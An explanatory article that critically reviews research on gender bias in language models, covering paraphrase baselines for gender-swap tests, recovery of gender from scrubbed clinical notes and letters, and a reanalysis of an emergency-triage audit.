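Yang and colleagues found a clear effect of gender in a different task. They took biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, from Bias in Bios, a collection labelled by occupation and gender. Two Qwen3 models classified each person as a professor or a nurse. For every biography, the researchers compared the original, a gender-swapped version, a matched paraphrase and a version with an irrelevant sentence in front.

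Across 4,472 biographies, the gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did on the larger model. In the signed regression, changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on both models, with a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰. This multiplies the odds by about 0.6. If the two professions were equally likely before the swap, the probability of "professor" would fall from 50 to 38 per cent.

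The models' log-odds were usually far from zero, with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 almost never changed the answer. The effect is real but matters little in this task, where the biography usually makes the profession obvious. A shift of the same size could change many more answers in a task with closer decisions, such as choosing between two adjacent triage levels.

### How far the objection goes

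Yang and colleagues' figures are less one-sided than their headline example. On the same exam questions, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 7.4 per cent of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0 per cent after the paraphrase. The difference was significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.038), as was the difference in JSD (p = 0.016), but neither would remain significant after correction for the four tests in that experiment. Still, the larger model's excess of 1.4 points is bigger than the smaller model's 0.8, and it would be odd to read the smaller model's figures as proof that gender doesn't matter.

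The small model's result is also compatible with a gender effect. Its p-value of 0.272 implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a 95 per cent interval for the excess runs from roughly −1.8 to 3.4 points. The upper end would mean about three more changed diagnoses per hundred patients, which would matter to a hospital. The MedPerturb reanalysis is even weaker evidence because it has only 100 cases, so a difference of one percentage point is one patient.

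To check that their method could detect an effect, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the models, "Is this patient male?" The answers flipped in 87 and 96 per cent of cases, and every measure was significant, but a triage bias would be far subtler. They also ran simulations in which JSD detected moderate effects that flip rates and mutual information nearly always missed. But the simulated effects were random shifts that averaged zero, so the simulations show how well JSD detects scattered changes, not how well it would detect a small, consistent shift against women.

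The main weakness of the null results is that they rely on unsigned distances, which can hide a consistent bias. Suppose a paraphrase raises the log-odds of "yes" by 0.5 for half the patients and lowers it by 0.5 for the others, while changing men into women lowers it by 0.5 for everyone. Both edits change the model's output by about the same amount, so a test on unsigned distances finds no difference. But the average effect is zero for the paraphrase and −0.5 for the swap. Yang and colleagues report no signed regression for MedPerturb, although the dataset records each patient's original gender, so their result there doesn't rule out a small bias against either women or men.

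Yang and colleagues' reanalysis of DiscrimEval has the same problem. DiscrimEval is a 2023 audit in which a model makes yes-or-no decisions about people in 70 social scenarios. Yang and colleagues compared a white 60-year-old man with 14 profiles that each differed from him in gender, race or age. On Llama 3.1 70B, changing the man to a woman raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 0.33, and changing him from white to Black raised it by 1.00. None of the 14 changes moved the two Llama models' answers significantly further than a matched paraphrase did. All of these tests measured the size of a shift but not its direction. Yang and colleagues give the average signed shift for each profile but not for the paraphrases, so the paraphrases may have pushed answers equally far in both directions while the profiles pushed them mostly one way. They used different models from the original audit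 and do not claim to contradict it.

A paraphrase may also change the meaning. "Fairly intense" may be a little worse than "somewhat intense", and a doctor could reasonably react to the difference. In a short medical post, almost any word that an editor can replace describes a symptom or how sure the patient is of it. The gender swap then has to affect the model's output more than a small clinical change does, which is harder than exceeding the effect of a harmless rewording. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a null result means only that the swap was indistinguishable from their chosen baseline.

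Inserting a neutral word in the same position avoids some of this trouble. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) describes a test for race in which five models received the same text with "White", "Black" or "standing" inserted at the same point. Average F1, a measure of accuracy, rose by 0.025 with "White" and 0.102 with "Black", and fell by 0.008 with "standing". The presence of an extra word therefore did not explain the shifts. Gender is harder to test this way because English has no neutral counterpart as ordinary as "she".

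Researchers can also make a null result more informative by reporting which effects they would have detected. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) did this in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, which tested names that signal race and gender. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant, so they added artificial disparities to the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them. It estimated an added difference of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. They also decided in advance that a penalty of 0.067 positions would be large enough to matter. They could rule out a penalty of that size in hiring rankings, but not in lending or triage.

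### Questions to ask of a flip rate

A model can give different judgements on the same text when it is run twice, so the changes after a gender swap should first be compared with the changes on repetition. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested models that grade call-centre staff. One model changed 5.41 per cent of its judgements after the edits under test and 1.33 per cent on repetition. The study treats the excess as unfairness, which is premature because repetition controls for randomness in the output but not for sensitivity to wording. In the MedPerturb reanalysis, 14 of 24 combinations of rewrite, question and model exceeded the noise from repeated sampling, but 12 of those 14 did not significantly exceed the paraphrase baseline.

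Switching off random sampling also doesn't show whether a gender swap changes more than a paraphrase does. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) switches it off and attributes the remaining differences to the phrase added to each case. The phrase does cause them, but the model may have reacted to the presence of the phrase rather than to what it says about the patient.

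The hospital therefore needs the flip rate for a rewording of the same size, ideally from the same tool that made the swap, since that tool may make other changes to the text. If the rewording changes 7 per cent of scores, the swap's 8 per cent is little evidence of an effect of sex. The hospital should then count how many of the changes rated women as less urgent and how many rated men as less urgent, and check whether paraphrases show a similar imbalance. It also needs a confidence interval for the directional effect, to see how large a bias the test could have missed. If the model's probabilities are available, the hospital should compare those as well.

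## What still reveals gender after the gendered words are removed

A hospital could delete every word that states a patient's sex so that a model can't treat women and men differently, but this only works if the rest of the text doesn't reveal the patient's sex. Researchers check whether it does with *recovery tests*, in which they remove the gendered words and have a classifier or a language model guess the person's gender.

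### Short word lists

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of whether gender can be recovered from online biographies after gendered words are removed. They collected 397,340 biographies covering 28 occupations and inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. They then deleted first names, the titles "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms", and eight pronouns, including "he" and "herself".

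They then trained classifiers to guess the gender of the person described. The training sample had 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations, so occupation did not reveal gender and random guessing would be right half the time. A classifier that only recorded which words appeared in the text was right 65.5 per cent of the time, and a small neural network 68.2 per cent.

The network gives each word a weight, called attention, which sets how much the word contributes to the result. "Women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" received the most attention in total. A longer list of words to remove would have included all five. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues also plotted how strongly every word in the vocabulary correlated with gender, and concluded that removing all the correlated words was not feasible.

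The biographies also allowed them to test what the leftover information might do. They trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation and compared how often these recognised women and men in the same job:

Gap = P(predicted y | woman, occupation y) − P(predicted y | man, occupation y)

On unscrubbed text, the word-based classifier recognised 71 per cent of the male surgeons and 54.5 per cent of the female ones. Women made up 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6 per cent of those the classifier identified correctly, so a recruiter who searched with it would see an even smaller share of women. Across occupations, the classifiers tended to recognise people of the more common gender more reliably. The correlation between this gender gap and the share of women in the occupation was between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three classifiers tested. Scrubbing narrowed the gaps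 with almost no loss of accuracy, but the correlation was still 0.71 to 0.74.

Scrubbing gendered words from the training data also does not stop a model from responding to pronouns. When De-Arteaga and colleagues gave unscrubbed biographies to a network trained on scrubbed ones, it put more attention on "she" than a network trained on unscrubbed biographies did. They attribute this to the network's word embeddings, numerical representations of words learned from other text, which already contain information about "she".

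Patient notes can reveal far more than biographies. Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to guess patients' gender from a collection of about 1,300 clinical documents. They measured its success by the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

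If "female" counts as the positive answer, TP and TN are the numbers of women and men the model classifies correctly, FP is the number of men it misclassifies as women, and FN is the number of women it misclassifies as men. A perfect classifier has an MCC of 1, and a random one has an MCC of about 0. If there are equal numbers of women and men and the model misclassifies as many women as men, accuracy is (1 + MCC) / 2.

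BERT scored 0.94 on the original notes, which corresponds to roughly 97 per cent accuracy. Minot and colleagues then deleted 20 hand-picked words, such as common pronouns, and trained the model again. It scored −0.06 after one pass through the training data, no better than chance, but 0.88 after ten. A version of BERT adapted to hospital notes fell from 0.92 to 0.00 and then rose to 0.56. The deletion had removed the clues that the models learn fastest, and with more training they found others. If a classifier fails to recover gender from edited text, it may therefore only need more training.

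### Longer lists

Minot and colleagues also tried to choose the words systematically, using notes from MIMIC-III, a database of 46,520 intensive-care patients. They ranked all words by how often they appear in women's notes, and again by how often they appear in men's. A word with ranks r_f and r_m contributes the following to the total difference between the two sets, up to a constant:

|1/r_f^α − 1/r_m^α|^(1/(α+1)), with α = 1/3

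For example, a hypothetical word ranked 10th in women's notes and 1,000th in men's contributes 0.47. One ranked 10,000th and 1,000,000th contributes only 0.08, although the ratio between the ranks is the same. The measure therefore gives more weight to common words, whose deletion should make the most difference.

When Minot and colleagues deleted the first 268 words on this list, which account for 10 per cent of the total difference, the MCC for guessing gender fell from above 0.9 to about 0.2. Further deletions had less effect until they had removed words accounting for nearly 80 per cent of the difference, when the score fell to about zero. More training might recover some of this loss, as it did with the 20-word list.

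Deleting the words did little harm to the medical task at first. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise the ten most common diagnoses, and for six of them, performance held up until the deleted words accounted for about 80 per cent of the difference. Only the classifier for urinary tract infections lost all its predictive power. These infections differ between the sexes for anatomical reasons, but this classifier also started as the weakest, at about 0.2. The others started between 0.29 and 0.67, well short of what a hospital would need, so the experiment doesn't show that a good diagnostic model could do without those words.

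Recommendation letters reveal much less. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, identified the applicant's gender from the original letters 99.9 per cent of the time. When Alexander and colleagues replaced the male terms with female ones and retrained the model, its accuracy fell to 63.3 per cent. A classifier that always answered "male" would do better, because 69 per cent of the letters are about men, although the researchers describe their result as well above chance.

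A fairer measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of women and the share of men that the model identifies correctly. Any strategy that ignores the text scores 50 per cent. DistilBERT scored 57.3 per cent, Llama 2 scored 56.3 and RoBERTa scored 55. With about 900 letters in the test set, the standard error is roughly 1.7 points, so the DistilBERT result is very unlikely to be chance. The letters still contain information about gender, but these models could detect only a little of it.

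Alexander and colleagues then tried to remove the remaining gender cues. They used two methods to find the words that most revealed gender. SHAP uses the Shapley value to estimate how much each word contributed to a model's guess. TF-IDF picks out words that are frequent in one group of letters and distinctive of it. They took the top ten nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender from each method, blanked them out and retrained the models.

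This had very little effect. DistilBERT's balanced accuracy fell from 57.3 per cent to 56 with the SHAP words and 57 with the TF-IDF words. RoBERTa's rose from 55 to 57 with the SHAP words and fell to 54 with the TF-IDF words. All of these changes could be noise.

The drop in Llama 2's score, an apparent exception, is poor evidence that the deleted words had carried the information. Its macro F1, an average of one accuracy score for each gender, fell from 0.561 to 0.408, while its overall accuracy rose to 69 per cent and its balanced accuracy was 50 per cent. A model that answers "male" to every letter would get exactly these three scores. The retrained model had probably stopped distinguishing between letters, possibly because the blanks disrupted its training.

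Such lists are hard to apply. "Delightful", "wonderful" and "children" pointed to women, and "respectful", "humble", "military" and "combat" to men. When the researchers blanked out "leadership" in a selected set of letters, nine guesses changed from male to female and three from female to male. A committee could do without "delightful", but "military" and "leadership" may describe an applicant's actual experience. Alexander and colleagues warn that removing such cues would hide good qualities and important experiences.

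### Clinical content

The same problem is more severe in medical text, because a patient's symptoms and treatment can depend on sex. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) examined what remains after *de-identification*, the removal of details that could identify a person. One of their test sets has 1,249 patient cases from MedQA, the exam questions that Yang and colleagues used for their paraphrase test. For the main test, they had GPT-4o-mini read each text and choose between "male" and "female" for a particular person, rather than training a classifier.

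The result is given as an *AUC*, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman. An AUC of 0.5 means the model can't tell them apart, and 1 means it always ranks them correctly. A general preference for one answer doesn't affect the AUC. After a first program had removed identifying details, the AUC was about 0.89. Further programs then removed or neutralised the remaining sex words on a fixed list, and the AUC fell to between 0.72 and 0.74. Whether a program blanked out "he" or changed it to "they" made little difference.

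Duong and colleagues' own program, SACC, also tries to work out whom each word describes. De-identification makes this harder because it removes the names that pronouns refer to. In the MedQA cases, SACC could not determine whom 41 per cent of the words it edited referred to. When the researchers made it leave such words unchanged, the text revealed more about gender.

To compare edits, they used a leakage score:

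L = (p − π) / (1 − π), with negative values set to 0

Here π is the probability the model gives to the person's true sex before reading the text, and p is the probability after reading it. If π is 0.5 and p is 0.9, the text has moved the model 80 per cent of the way to certainty, so L is 0.8. SACC usually lowered the score for sex by about 0.42. In 22 cases, however, it apparently mistook a word about a protected person for a word about someone else, and the score fell only from 1.00 to 0.93. Missing a single word can therefore undo almost all the effect of the editing.

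Missed words explain little of the remaining leakage. Of the 1,513 people whose sex the model had to guess, 874 still counted as leaking after SACC's edits, meaning that p exceeded π by more than 0.05. Only 4 per cent of their texts still contained a word from the list, usually a term for a relative, while 32 per cent mentioned pregnancy, menstruation, or gynaecological or urological anatomy. At least 64 per cent contained neither. Duong and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining leakage comes from clinical content that no list of gendered words covers.

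They reached this conclusion by elimination, without deleting the clinical content to see whether the leakage stopped. Some of the 874 may be lucky guesses, because GPT-4o-mini tends to answer "male" when the sex words are gone, which is right for every man whatever his record contains. After SACC's edits, the text pushed the model towards the wrong sex for 30 per cent of the women and 17 per cent of the men. The AUC is a safer measure of the remaining information because the tendency to answer "male" doesn't inflate it.

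The MIMIC-III notes give a better idea of what the clinical clues are. "Flomax", a drug for prostate problems, was the 11th most gendered word in them, and "hypothyroidism", which is more common in women, was the 12th. Minot and colleagues compared this ranking with one based on BERT's embeddings, which reflects how close each word is in meaning to words such as "she" and "he":

| Word | Rank in the patient notes | Rank in BERT's embeddings |
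|---|---|---|
| husband | 4 | 860 |
| Flomax | 11 | 10,891 |
| hypothyroidism | 12 | 17,831 |
| grandmother | 3,571 | 4 |

A list of gendered words based on meaning would delete "grandmother", which refers to a woman, and keep "Flomax", which has no gendered meaning. But a note that mentions a grandmother could be about a patient of either sex, while "Flomax" strongly suggests a male patient.

A language model can also combine clues that are weak on their own. Duong and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts from the edited MedQA cases, and it reached an AUC of only 0.62. GPT-4o-mini did better without training on the task, probably because it had already learned which conditions are more common in women or men. A hospital that tested its scrubbed notes only with a word-count classifier would underestimate what a language model can infer from them.

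Removing the sex words did not make the cases harder to solve. GPT-4o-mini answered 73.0 per cent of the exam questions correctly with or without SACC's edits. The edits kept the clinical content, which explains both the unchanged accuracy and why so much information about sex remained.

### When a wrong guess looks like protection

Duong and colleagues demonstrate a flaw in the leakage score with a deliberately bad edit. Their SWAP program replaces sex words with their opposites, so that "he" becomes "she" and "wife" becomes "husband". The average probability that GPT-4o-mini gave to the person's true sex fell to 0.25. Because the leakage score treats every negative value as zero, SWAP was wrongly rated the most private edit of the MedQA cases. SWAP also ranked as most private on plain accuracy, since the model usually guessed the wrong sex.

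But the information was still in the text. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini that the sex words had been reversed, the average probability it gave to the true sex rose to 0.77. This was already apparent from the earlier AUC of 0.18, since an AUC far below 0.5 means that the model separates women from men well but attaches the wrong labels. A recovery test should therefore report how far the result is from chance in either direction.

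In SWAP, the gender swap moved GPT-4o-mini towards the wrong sex for 74 per cent of people, so the stated sex usually outweighed the clinical content when the two conflicted. For about a quarter, the model still favoured the true sex. In a swap experiment, a model may still treat some of the "men" made from women's records as women, which would weaken any effect of the swap. But a scoring model doesn't have to infer the patient's sex, so these shares may not apply to triage.

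### Guessing the sex of a neutral patient

In all these tests the person had a known sex, so the researchers could check the guess. Another kind of test uses invented patients with no specified sex. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 50 cases written by clinicians across 44 medical specialties. The clinicians left out the patient's sex and designed each case so that it should make no difference to the initial diagnosis. Four models then had to answer "male" or "female". Since neither answer is correct, the test measures what a model assumes when it has to choose, not how much information about sex the text contains.

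The researchers put each case to each model ten times at three temperatures, a setting that controls how random the answers are. They also repeated the test with permission to abstain. In a third test, they stated the patient's sex and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. The results at the middle temperature, 0.5, were:

| Model | Answered "female" when forced to choose | Abstained when allowed | Named different diagnoses for women and men |
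|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 100% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 61% | 58% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 84% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 80% | 58% |

Gemini leans the opposite way from the other three models on the gender of the typical patient. The percentages are less precise than they look. The published 95 per cent interval for GPT-4o-mini, 66 to 75 per cent, was calculated as if its 500 answers were independent, but they come from only 50 cases. If the model answers a given case the same way nearly every time, the interval should be closer to 57 to 83 per cent. By the same reasoning, the results for DeepSeek and Claude are compatible with no overall preference. All four models are older, and newer ones may behave differently.

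The models' answers depended heavily on the specialty. Every model labelled every psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology patient female, and every cardiology and urology patient male. (The paper's discussion section once lists cardiology among the female specialties, which contradicts its results.) But there were only 50 cases for 44 specialties, so most specialties can have only one case. A result of 100 per cent "female" for psychiatry may mean that a model gave the same answer to the same text ten times.

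Tsintsiper and colleagues argue that the models follow stereotypes rather than the actual frequency of disease. Depression and anxiety disorders are about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women, so a model that reflected this should sometimes answer "male". A calculation partly supports their argument. Temperature T raises the odds between two answers to the power 1/T. If a model's odds of "female" were 2 to 1, they would become 4 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5, and the model would answer "female" 80 per cent of the time. The observed 100 per cent implies that the original odds were steeper than 2 to 1.

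But a model that has to give a single answer may give the more likely one every time. The unanimous answers therefore show which sex the models rate as more likely for a psychiatry patient, but not how much more likely.

The models mostly stopped guessing when they could abstain, and GPT-4o-mini then never named a sex. Duong and colleagues found something similar when they asked for a person's sex or occupation in one word, without listing options, and allowed "unknown" as an answer. On edited MedQA cases, GPT-4o-mini gave a definite answer less than a tenth of the time, although it had separated women from men with an AUC above 0.7 in the forced-choice test. A model that declines to guess may therefore still have information about the patient's sex.

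Tsintsiper and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their third test. They reason that sex associations must persist inside the models, because the diagnoses differed between women and men even though the models would abstain from naming a sex. But the two tests used different texts. The diagnosis prompts stated the patient's sex, so that test measures how the models respond to an explicit statement, not what they infer from a neutral case.

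The diagnosis test also lacks a baseline for random variation, because the researchers compared the women's lists with the men's but not with a second set of lists for the same women. They measured overlap as the number of shared diagnoses divided by the number of distinct diagnoses across both lists, so two lists of five that share four score 4/6, or 0.67. For GPT-4o-mini, the average overlap fell from 0.76 at the lowest temperature to 0.50 at the highest. The patients' sex was equally clear at every temperature, so randomness must account for much of that fall, and it may also account for part of the difference at lower temperatures.

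### Forced choices about ADHD

In *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) gave GPT-4o sentences describing symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), based on posts from an online forum. In each prompt, the model had to match one sentence to one of three words. In the explicit version, the words were "women", "men" and "basketball", with "basketball" included to check that the model wasn't answering at random. The implicit version replaced "women" and "men" with a woman's name and a man's name, such as Kristin and Shawn.

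GPT-4o chose women less often when the options were names than when they were explicit words. For sentences about the combined subtype, which includes inattention and hyperactivity, it chose "women" in 93.1 per cent of its gendered answers but a woman's name in 60.7 per cent. For inattention alone, the female share fell from 80.4 per cent with explicit words to 38.5 per cent with names, so the majority switched from women to men.

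Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that the word "women" may trigger training meant to reduce bias, which then overcorrects. A simpler possible explanation is the order of the options. The explicit prompts always listed "women" before "men", while the implicit prompts always listed the man's name first. If GPT-4o favoured women 76.9 per cent of the time in both versions before any effect of order, and coming first added 16.2 points to an option's share, women's share would be 93.1 per cent in the explicit version and 60.7 per cent in the implicit version, which are the observed figures.

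A fixed preference for the first option can't fully explain the results, because the two versions differed much less for sentences about hyperactivity alone. But the researchers did not vary the order of the options, so the experiment can't separate the effect of order from that of wording. The 250 sentences for the combined subtype also come from only ten symptoms, which the researchers paired and rephrased.

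The 60.7 per cent is close to the share of women among adults with the combined subtype at a group of Dutch clinics (61.3 per cent). This doesn't make the implicit version unbiased, because the same answers would look skewed towards women if compared with the traditional ratio of between 1.6 and 2 men diagnosed for every woman.

Even with a perfect design, the experiment would measure an association, not the effect of a gender cue on a decision. In a triage record or a patient's question, the cue is part of the input and the model produces a judgement. In this experiment, the input is a symptom and the answer is "women" or "Kristin". The model is never given a patient's gender or asked to decide whether anyone has ADHD.

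The association can't stand in for the effect either. Write s for the symptoms, D for a diagnosis, and F and M for female and male. By Bayes' theorem,

P(D | s, F) / P(D | s, M) = [P(F | D, s) / P(M | D, s)] ÷ [P(F | s) / P(M | s)]

The left side compares how often women and men with the same symptoms receive the diagnosis, which is what a gender swap would test. The forced choice is at best a rough guide to the last bracket, the model's odds that a person with these symptoms is a woman. If women made up 93 per cent of people with the symptoms and also 93 per cent of those diagnosed, the two brackets would be equal and women and men would be equally likely to receive the diagnosis. If women made up a smaller share of those diagnosed, there would be a bias against them despite the same association. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan accept this limit and say that their results are not enough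 to draw conclusions about diagnosis.

### Recoverable is not the same as used

If scrubbed text contains no information about gender, no model can use it to treat women and men differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that if the scrubbed biographies of female and male surgeons have the same distribution, any classifier that reads only those biographies must correctly identify women and men as surgeons equally often. It is therefore reassuring when a model fails to guess gender from scrubbed text, provided that it is at least as capable as the model that will make the decisions.

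A successful recovery test shows that the text still reveals sex, but not that another model uses that information. Suppose that a triage model uses only heart rate. If the note mentions a hysterectomy, a classifier can recover the patient's sex with near certainty, but deleting the word wouldn't change the triage score. The classifier is trained to predict sex, while the triage model is trained to predict urgency, which encourages it to use signs of sex only if they improve that prediction.

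A model can use gender without recognising women and men at different rates. The occupation network in *Bias in Bios* put some attention on the word "women" even for occupations where it recognised both groups about equally often. A difference in those rates also doesn't prove that a model has inferred gender. Female and male surgeons may work in different specialties and describe different operations, and a classifier could recognise one group less often for that reason alone.

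De-Arteaga and colleagues found more direct evidence that pronouns and titles affect predictions. They removed the first names from unscrubbed biographies and swapped the other gendered words on their list. This changed between 4.6 and 12.2 per cent of the predicted occupations, depending on the classifier. They had no paraphrase baseline, but the test does measure changes in the prediction itself. Indirect wording is harder to test this way, because replacing "military" or "Flomax" changes the facts about the person.

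The studies of patient notes and letters don't show whether a model uses the gender information that a classifier can recover. Minot and colleagues' diagnostic classifiers worked about as well without the most gendered words, but they may still have used those words when they were available. Alexander and colleagues had no data on which applicants the residency programme selected, so they couldn't test whether the remaining cues affected anyone's chances. To find out whether a model uses this information, researchers have to examine its decisions, for example by retraining a triage model on neutral notes or by removing the patient's sex from its prompt.

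## Emergency records: swapping the field and the text separately

Researchers can test whether a model uses the gender cues in a record by changing them and checking whether its decision changes. Guerra-Adames and colleagues did this with a model trained to copy the decisions of triage nurses at Bordeaux University Hospital. They swapped the sex field and the textual markers together, then swapped each one alone, with the other deleted. Their first preprint appeared in November 2025. In a revised version, *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, the main estimate is about half as large and the conclusions are more cautious.

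A nurse sees each patient as either a woman or a man, but a model trained to reproduce nurses' scores can score the same record both ways. If the nurses tended to rate women as less urgent, the model should too. The idea comes from hiring research, in which experimenters send employers matched applications from invented candidates. *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez et al., 2025) had already applied it to triage notes with four fine-tuned language models, and found that female patients received less urgent scores than otherwise identical male patients.

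*Cognitive biases in healthcare* (2025), a press release from Inserm, the French national institute for health research, gives the size of that earlier effect. For women, about 5 per cent of the scores became less urgent and 1.81 per cent more urgent. For men, 2.9 per cent became less urgent and 3.7 per cent more urgent. Inserm does not specify which records each pair of figures comes from. If they describe the two directions of the swap, the female version was rated less urgent in a net 3.2 per cent of pairs in one direction and 0.8 per cent in the other, an average of about 2.0 per cent.

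### How the model learned to triage

The Bordeaux data covered 2013 to 2021 and included 464,989 adult visits. The researchers dropped visits with missing data and visits from before 2016, so that every score used the five-level scale the hospital had introduced in 2015. They also dropped complaints and notes that referred to sex-specific conditions, and all patients at level 1, who were few and whose condition left little room for bias. That left 144,888 visits, fewer than a third of the adult total. The researchers used a random half for training and the other half, 72,444 visits, for testing.

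They compared several models and chose Mistral NeMo, which has 12 billion parameters. Fine-tuning adjusted a small set of added weights to make the nurse's score the model's most probable answer. To measure agreement with the nurses, the researchers used a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

κ_w = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij, with w_ij proportional to (i − j)²

O_ij is the share of patients to whom the nurse gave score i and the model gave score j. E_ij is the share we would expect if the nurse and the model had scored independently, each using every score as often as they actually did. A two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement. Mistral NeMo reached 0.718, against 0.501 for a random forest that used only word frequencies. MedGemma, a medical model more than twice the size of Mistral NeMo, did no better, at 0.715.

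Still, Mistral NeMo's recall was 0.67, so it missed the nurse's exact score for roughly a third of patients. The sex effect was much smaller, at about one patient in a hundred. With errors this large, the model could be somewhat more or less biased than the nurses it imitates.

A second model, Mistral Small (24 billion parameters), produced the swapped records. It received the patient's sex, the history of the present illness and the past medical history, and returned all three with the references to sex reversed. The other entries, including vital signs and complaint category, stayed the same.

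Two annotators classed 500 of the Bordeaux rewrites and 250 of the Boston rewrites as correct, incomplete or failed. They agreed on 494 from Bordeaux and 248 from Boston, and classed none as failed. "Incomplete" covered both missed pronouns and altered medical details. The researchers don't report how many rewrites were incomplete, so the check doesn't show how often the rewrites contained errors. A missed pronoun would probably weaken the measured effect, because the record would still contain a cue to the original sex. An altered symptom could raise or lower the score.

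### The full swap

For the second test, the researchers trained and tested a model on 76,432 visits from MIMIC-IV, a public database from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. When they swapped the field and the markers together, the scores changed as follows:

| Original records | Rewritten as | Became less urgent | Became more urgent | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordeaux, men | women | 4.9% | 3.6% | +1.3 |
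| Bordeaux, women | men | 3.8% | 4.6% | −0.8 |
| Boston, men | women | 14.8% | 12.8% | +2.0 |
| Boston, women | men | 13.2% | 15.7% | −2.5 |

(The first preprint attaches some of the Bordeaux percentages to the wrong direction. The table follows the counts in its appendix, which reproduce the published skews.)

At both hospitals, changing the patient from a man to a woman lowered the record's rated urgency on balance, and the reverse change raised it. The revised paper pools the two directions and reports a net disadvantage for the female version of 1.1 per 100 pairs in Bordeaux (95 per cent interval 0.9 to 1.3) and 2.2 per 100 pairs in Boston (1.7 to 2.7).

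Most of the changed answers cancelled each other out. In Bordeaux the flip rate was 8.4 per cent, with the female version rated less urgent in about 4.8 pairs per 100 and the male version in about 3.7. In Boston the flip rate was 28.2 per cent, split roughly 15 to 13. The researchers had no paraphrase baseline, so it is unknown how many of these flips a harmless rewording would also have caused. The directional effect is more reliable, because the Bordeaux skews suggest that rewriting alone could account for a shift of only about a quarter of a point.

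The source of the Boston text may explain why so many more scores changed there. In Bordeaux, the triage nurse who gave the score also wrote the note. The Boston text came from discharge notes, which hospital staff complete at the end of a stay, long after the nurse has given the score. The researchers cut these notes down to what someone could have known on arrival. A model that learns from text only loosely connected to the score will probably have more close decisions, which almost any edit can change. The Boston result shows that the method works in another language and health system, but it is poor evidence about how a nurse's own wording affects the score.

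Mistral NeMo was pre-trained on a great deal of general text and could have picked up its bias there, so the researchers also tested a much smaller model trained only on the Bordeaux training records. From the published shifts, the smaller model's net disadvantage for the female version comes to about 0.7 per 100 pairs, against 1.07 for Mistral NeMo. So the hospital's records are enough to produce most of the effect. The remaining difference could come from general text, but the two models also differ in design, size and accuracy, and the uncertainty around each estimate is a few tenths of a point.

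### Why 2.1 per cent became 1.1

The first preprint reported that identical presentations were about 2.1 per cent more likely to get a less urgent score when the patient was described as female. That figure is the difference between the two Bordeaux skews, 1.3 − (−0.8), so it counts the same disadvantage twice. The 2.1 is a total over 200 pairs, 100 from each direction, so the rate is 1.05 per 100 pairs. The same double counting turned Boston's 2.2 into 4.4.

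Writing s_MF for the skew when men become women and s_FM for the skew when women become men, we can split any pair of skews into two parts:

- sex effect = (s_MF − s_FM) / 2
- shared shift = (s_MF + s_FM) / 2

Only the sex effect reverses with the direction of the swap.

The correction also lowers the first preprint's estimate of about 220,000 additional undertriage assignments a year, which came from multiplying 20.9 million French emergency visits by one half, for women's share, and by 2.1 per cent. With 1.05 per cent, the estimate is about 110,000. The skew from women's own records, 0.8 per cent, is more appropriate for a count of women and gives about 84,000. Even this figure assumes that a result from a filtered third of one hospital's adult visits applies to every emergency visit in the country, and that the nurses share the model's bias exactly.

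Splitting the skews by urgency shows which patients the effect concerns. The appendix groups the records by the score they received before the swap:

| Score before the swap | Men to women | Women to men | Sex effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (most urgent) | +9.9 | +5.4 | 2.3 |
| 3 | +2.7 | −0.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | −2.8 | −4.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 (least urgent) | −12.7 | −9.0 | −1.9 |

The large shared shifts at the ends of the scale occur because records there can move in only one direction. A record at level 2 can't become more urgent, because the researchers had removed level 1, and a record at level 5 can't become less urgent. The first preprint describes the effect as largest at intermediate urgency, but its odds ratios count only moves towards greater urgency, which are impossible at level 2. When moves in both directions are counted, the female version's disadvantage is at least as large at level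 2 as at level 3, and delay is more dangerous at level 2. The reversal at level 5 is based on only 2,327 records.

### Field and text apart

To separate the two channels, Guerra-Adames and colleagues ran two further tests on the Bordeaux records. In the text-only test they deleted the sex field and swapped the gendered words in the notes. In the field-only test they deleted the notes and swapped the field. The last two columns below are a calculation from the published skews, not figures that the researchers report:

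| Test | Men to women | Women to men | Shared shift | Sex effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full swap | +1.3 | −0.8 | +0.25 | 1.05 |
| Text only | −10.3 | −12.3 | −11.3 | 1.0 |
| Field only | +3.8 | +3.8 | +3.8 | 0.0 |

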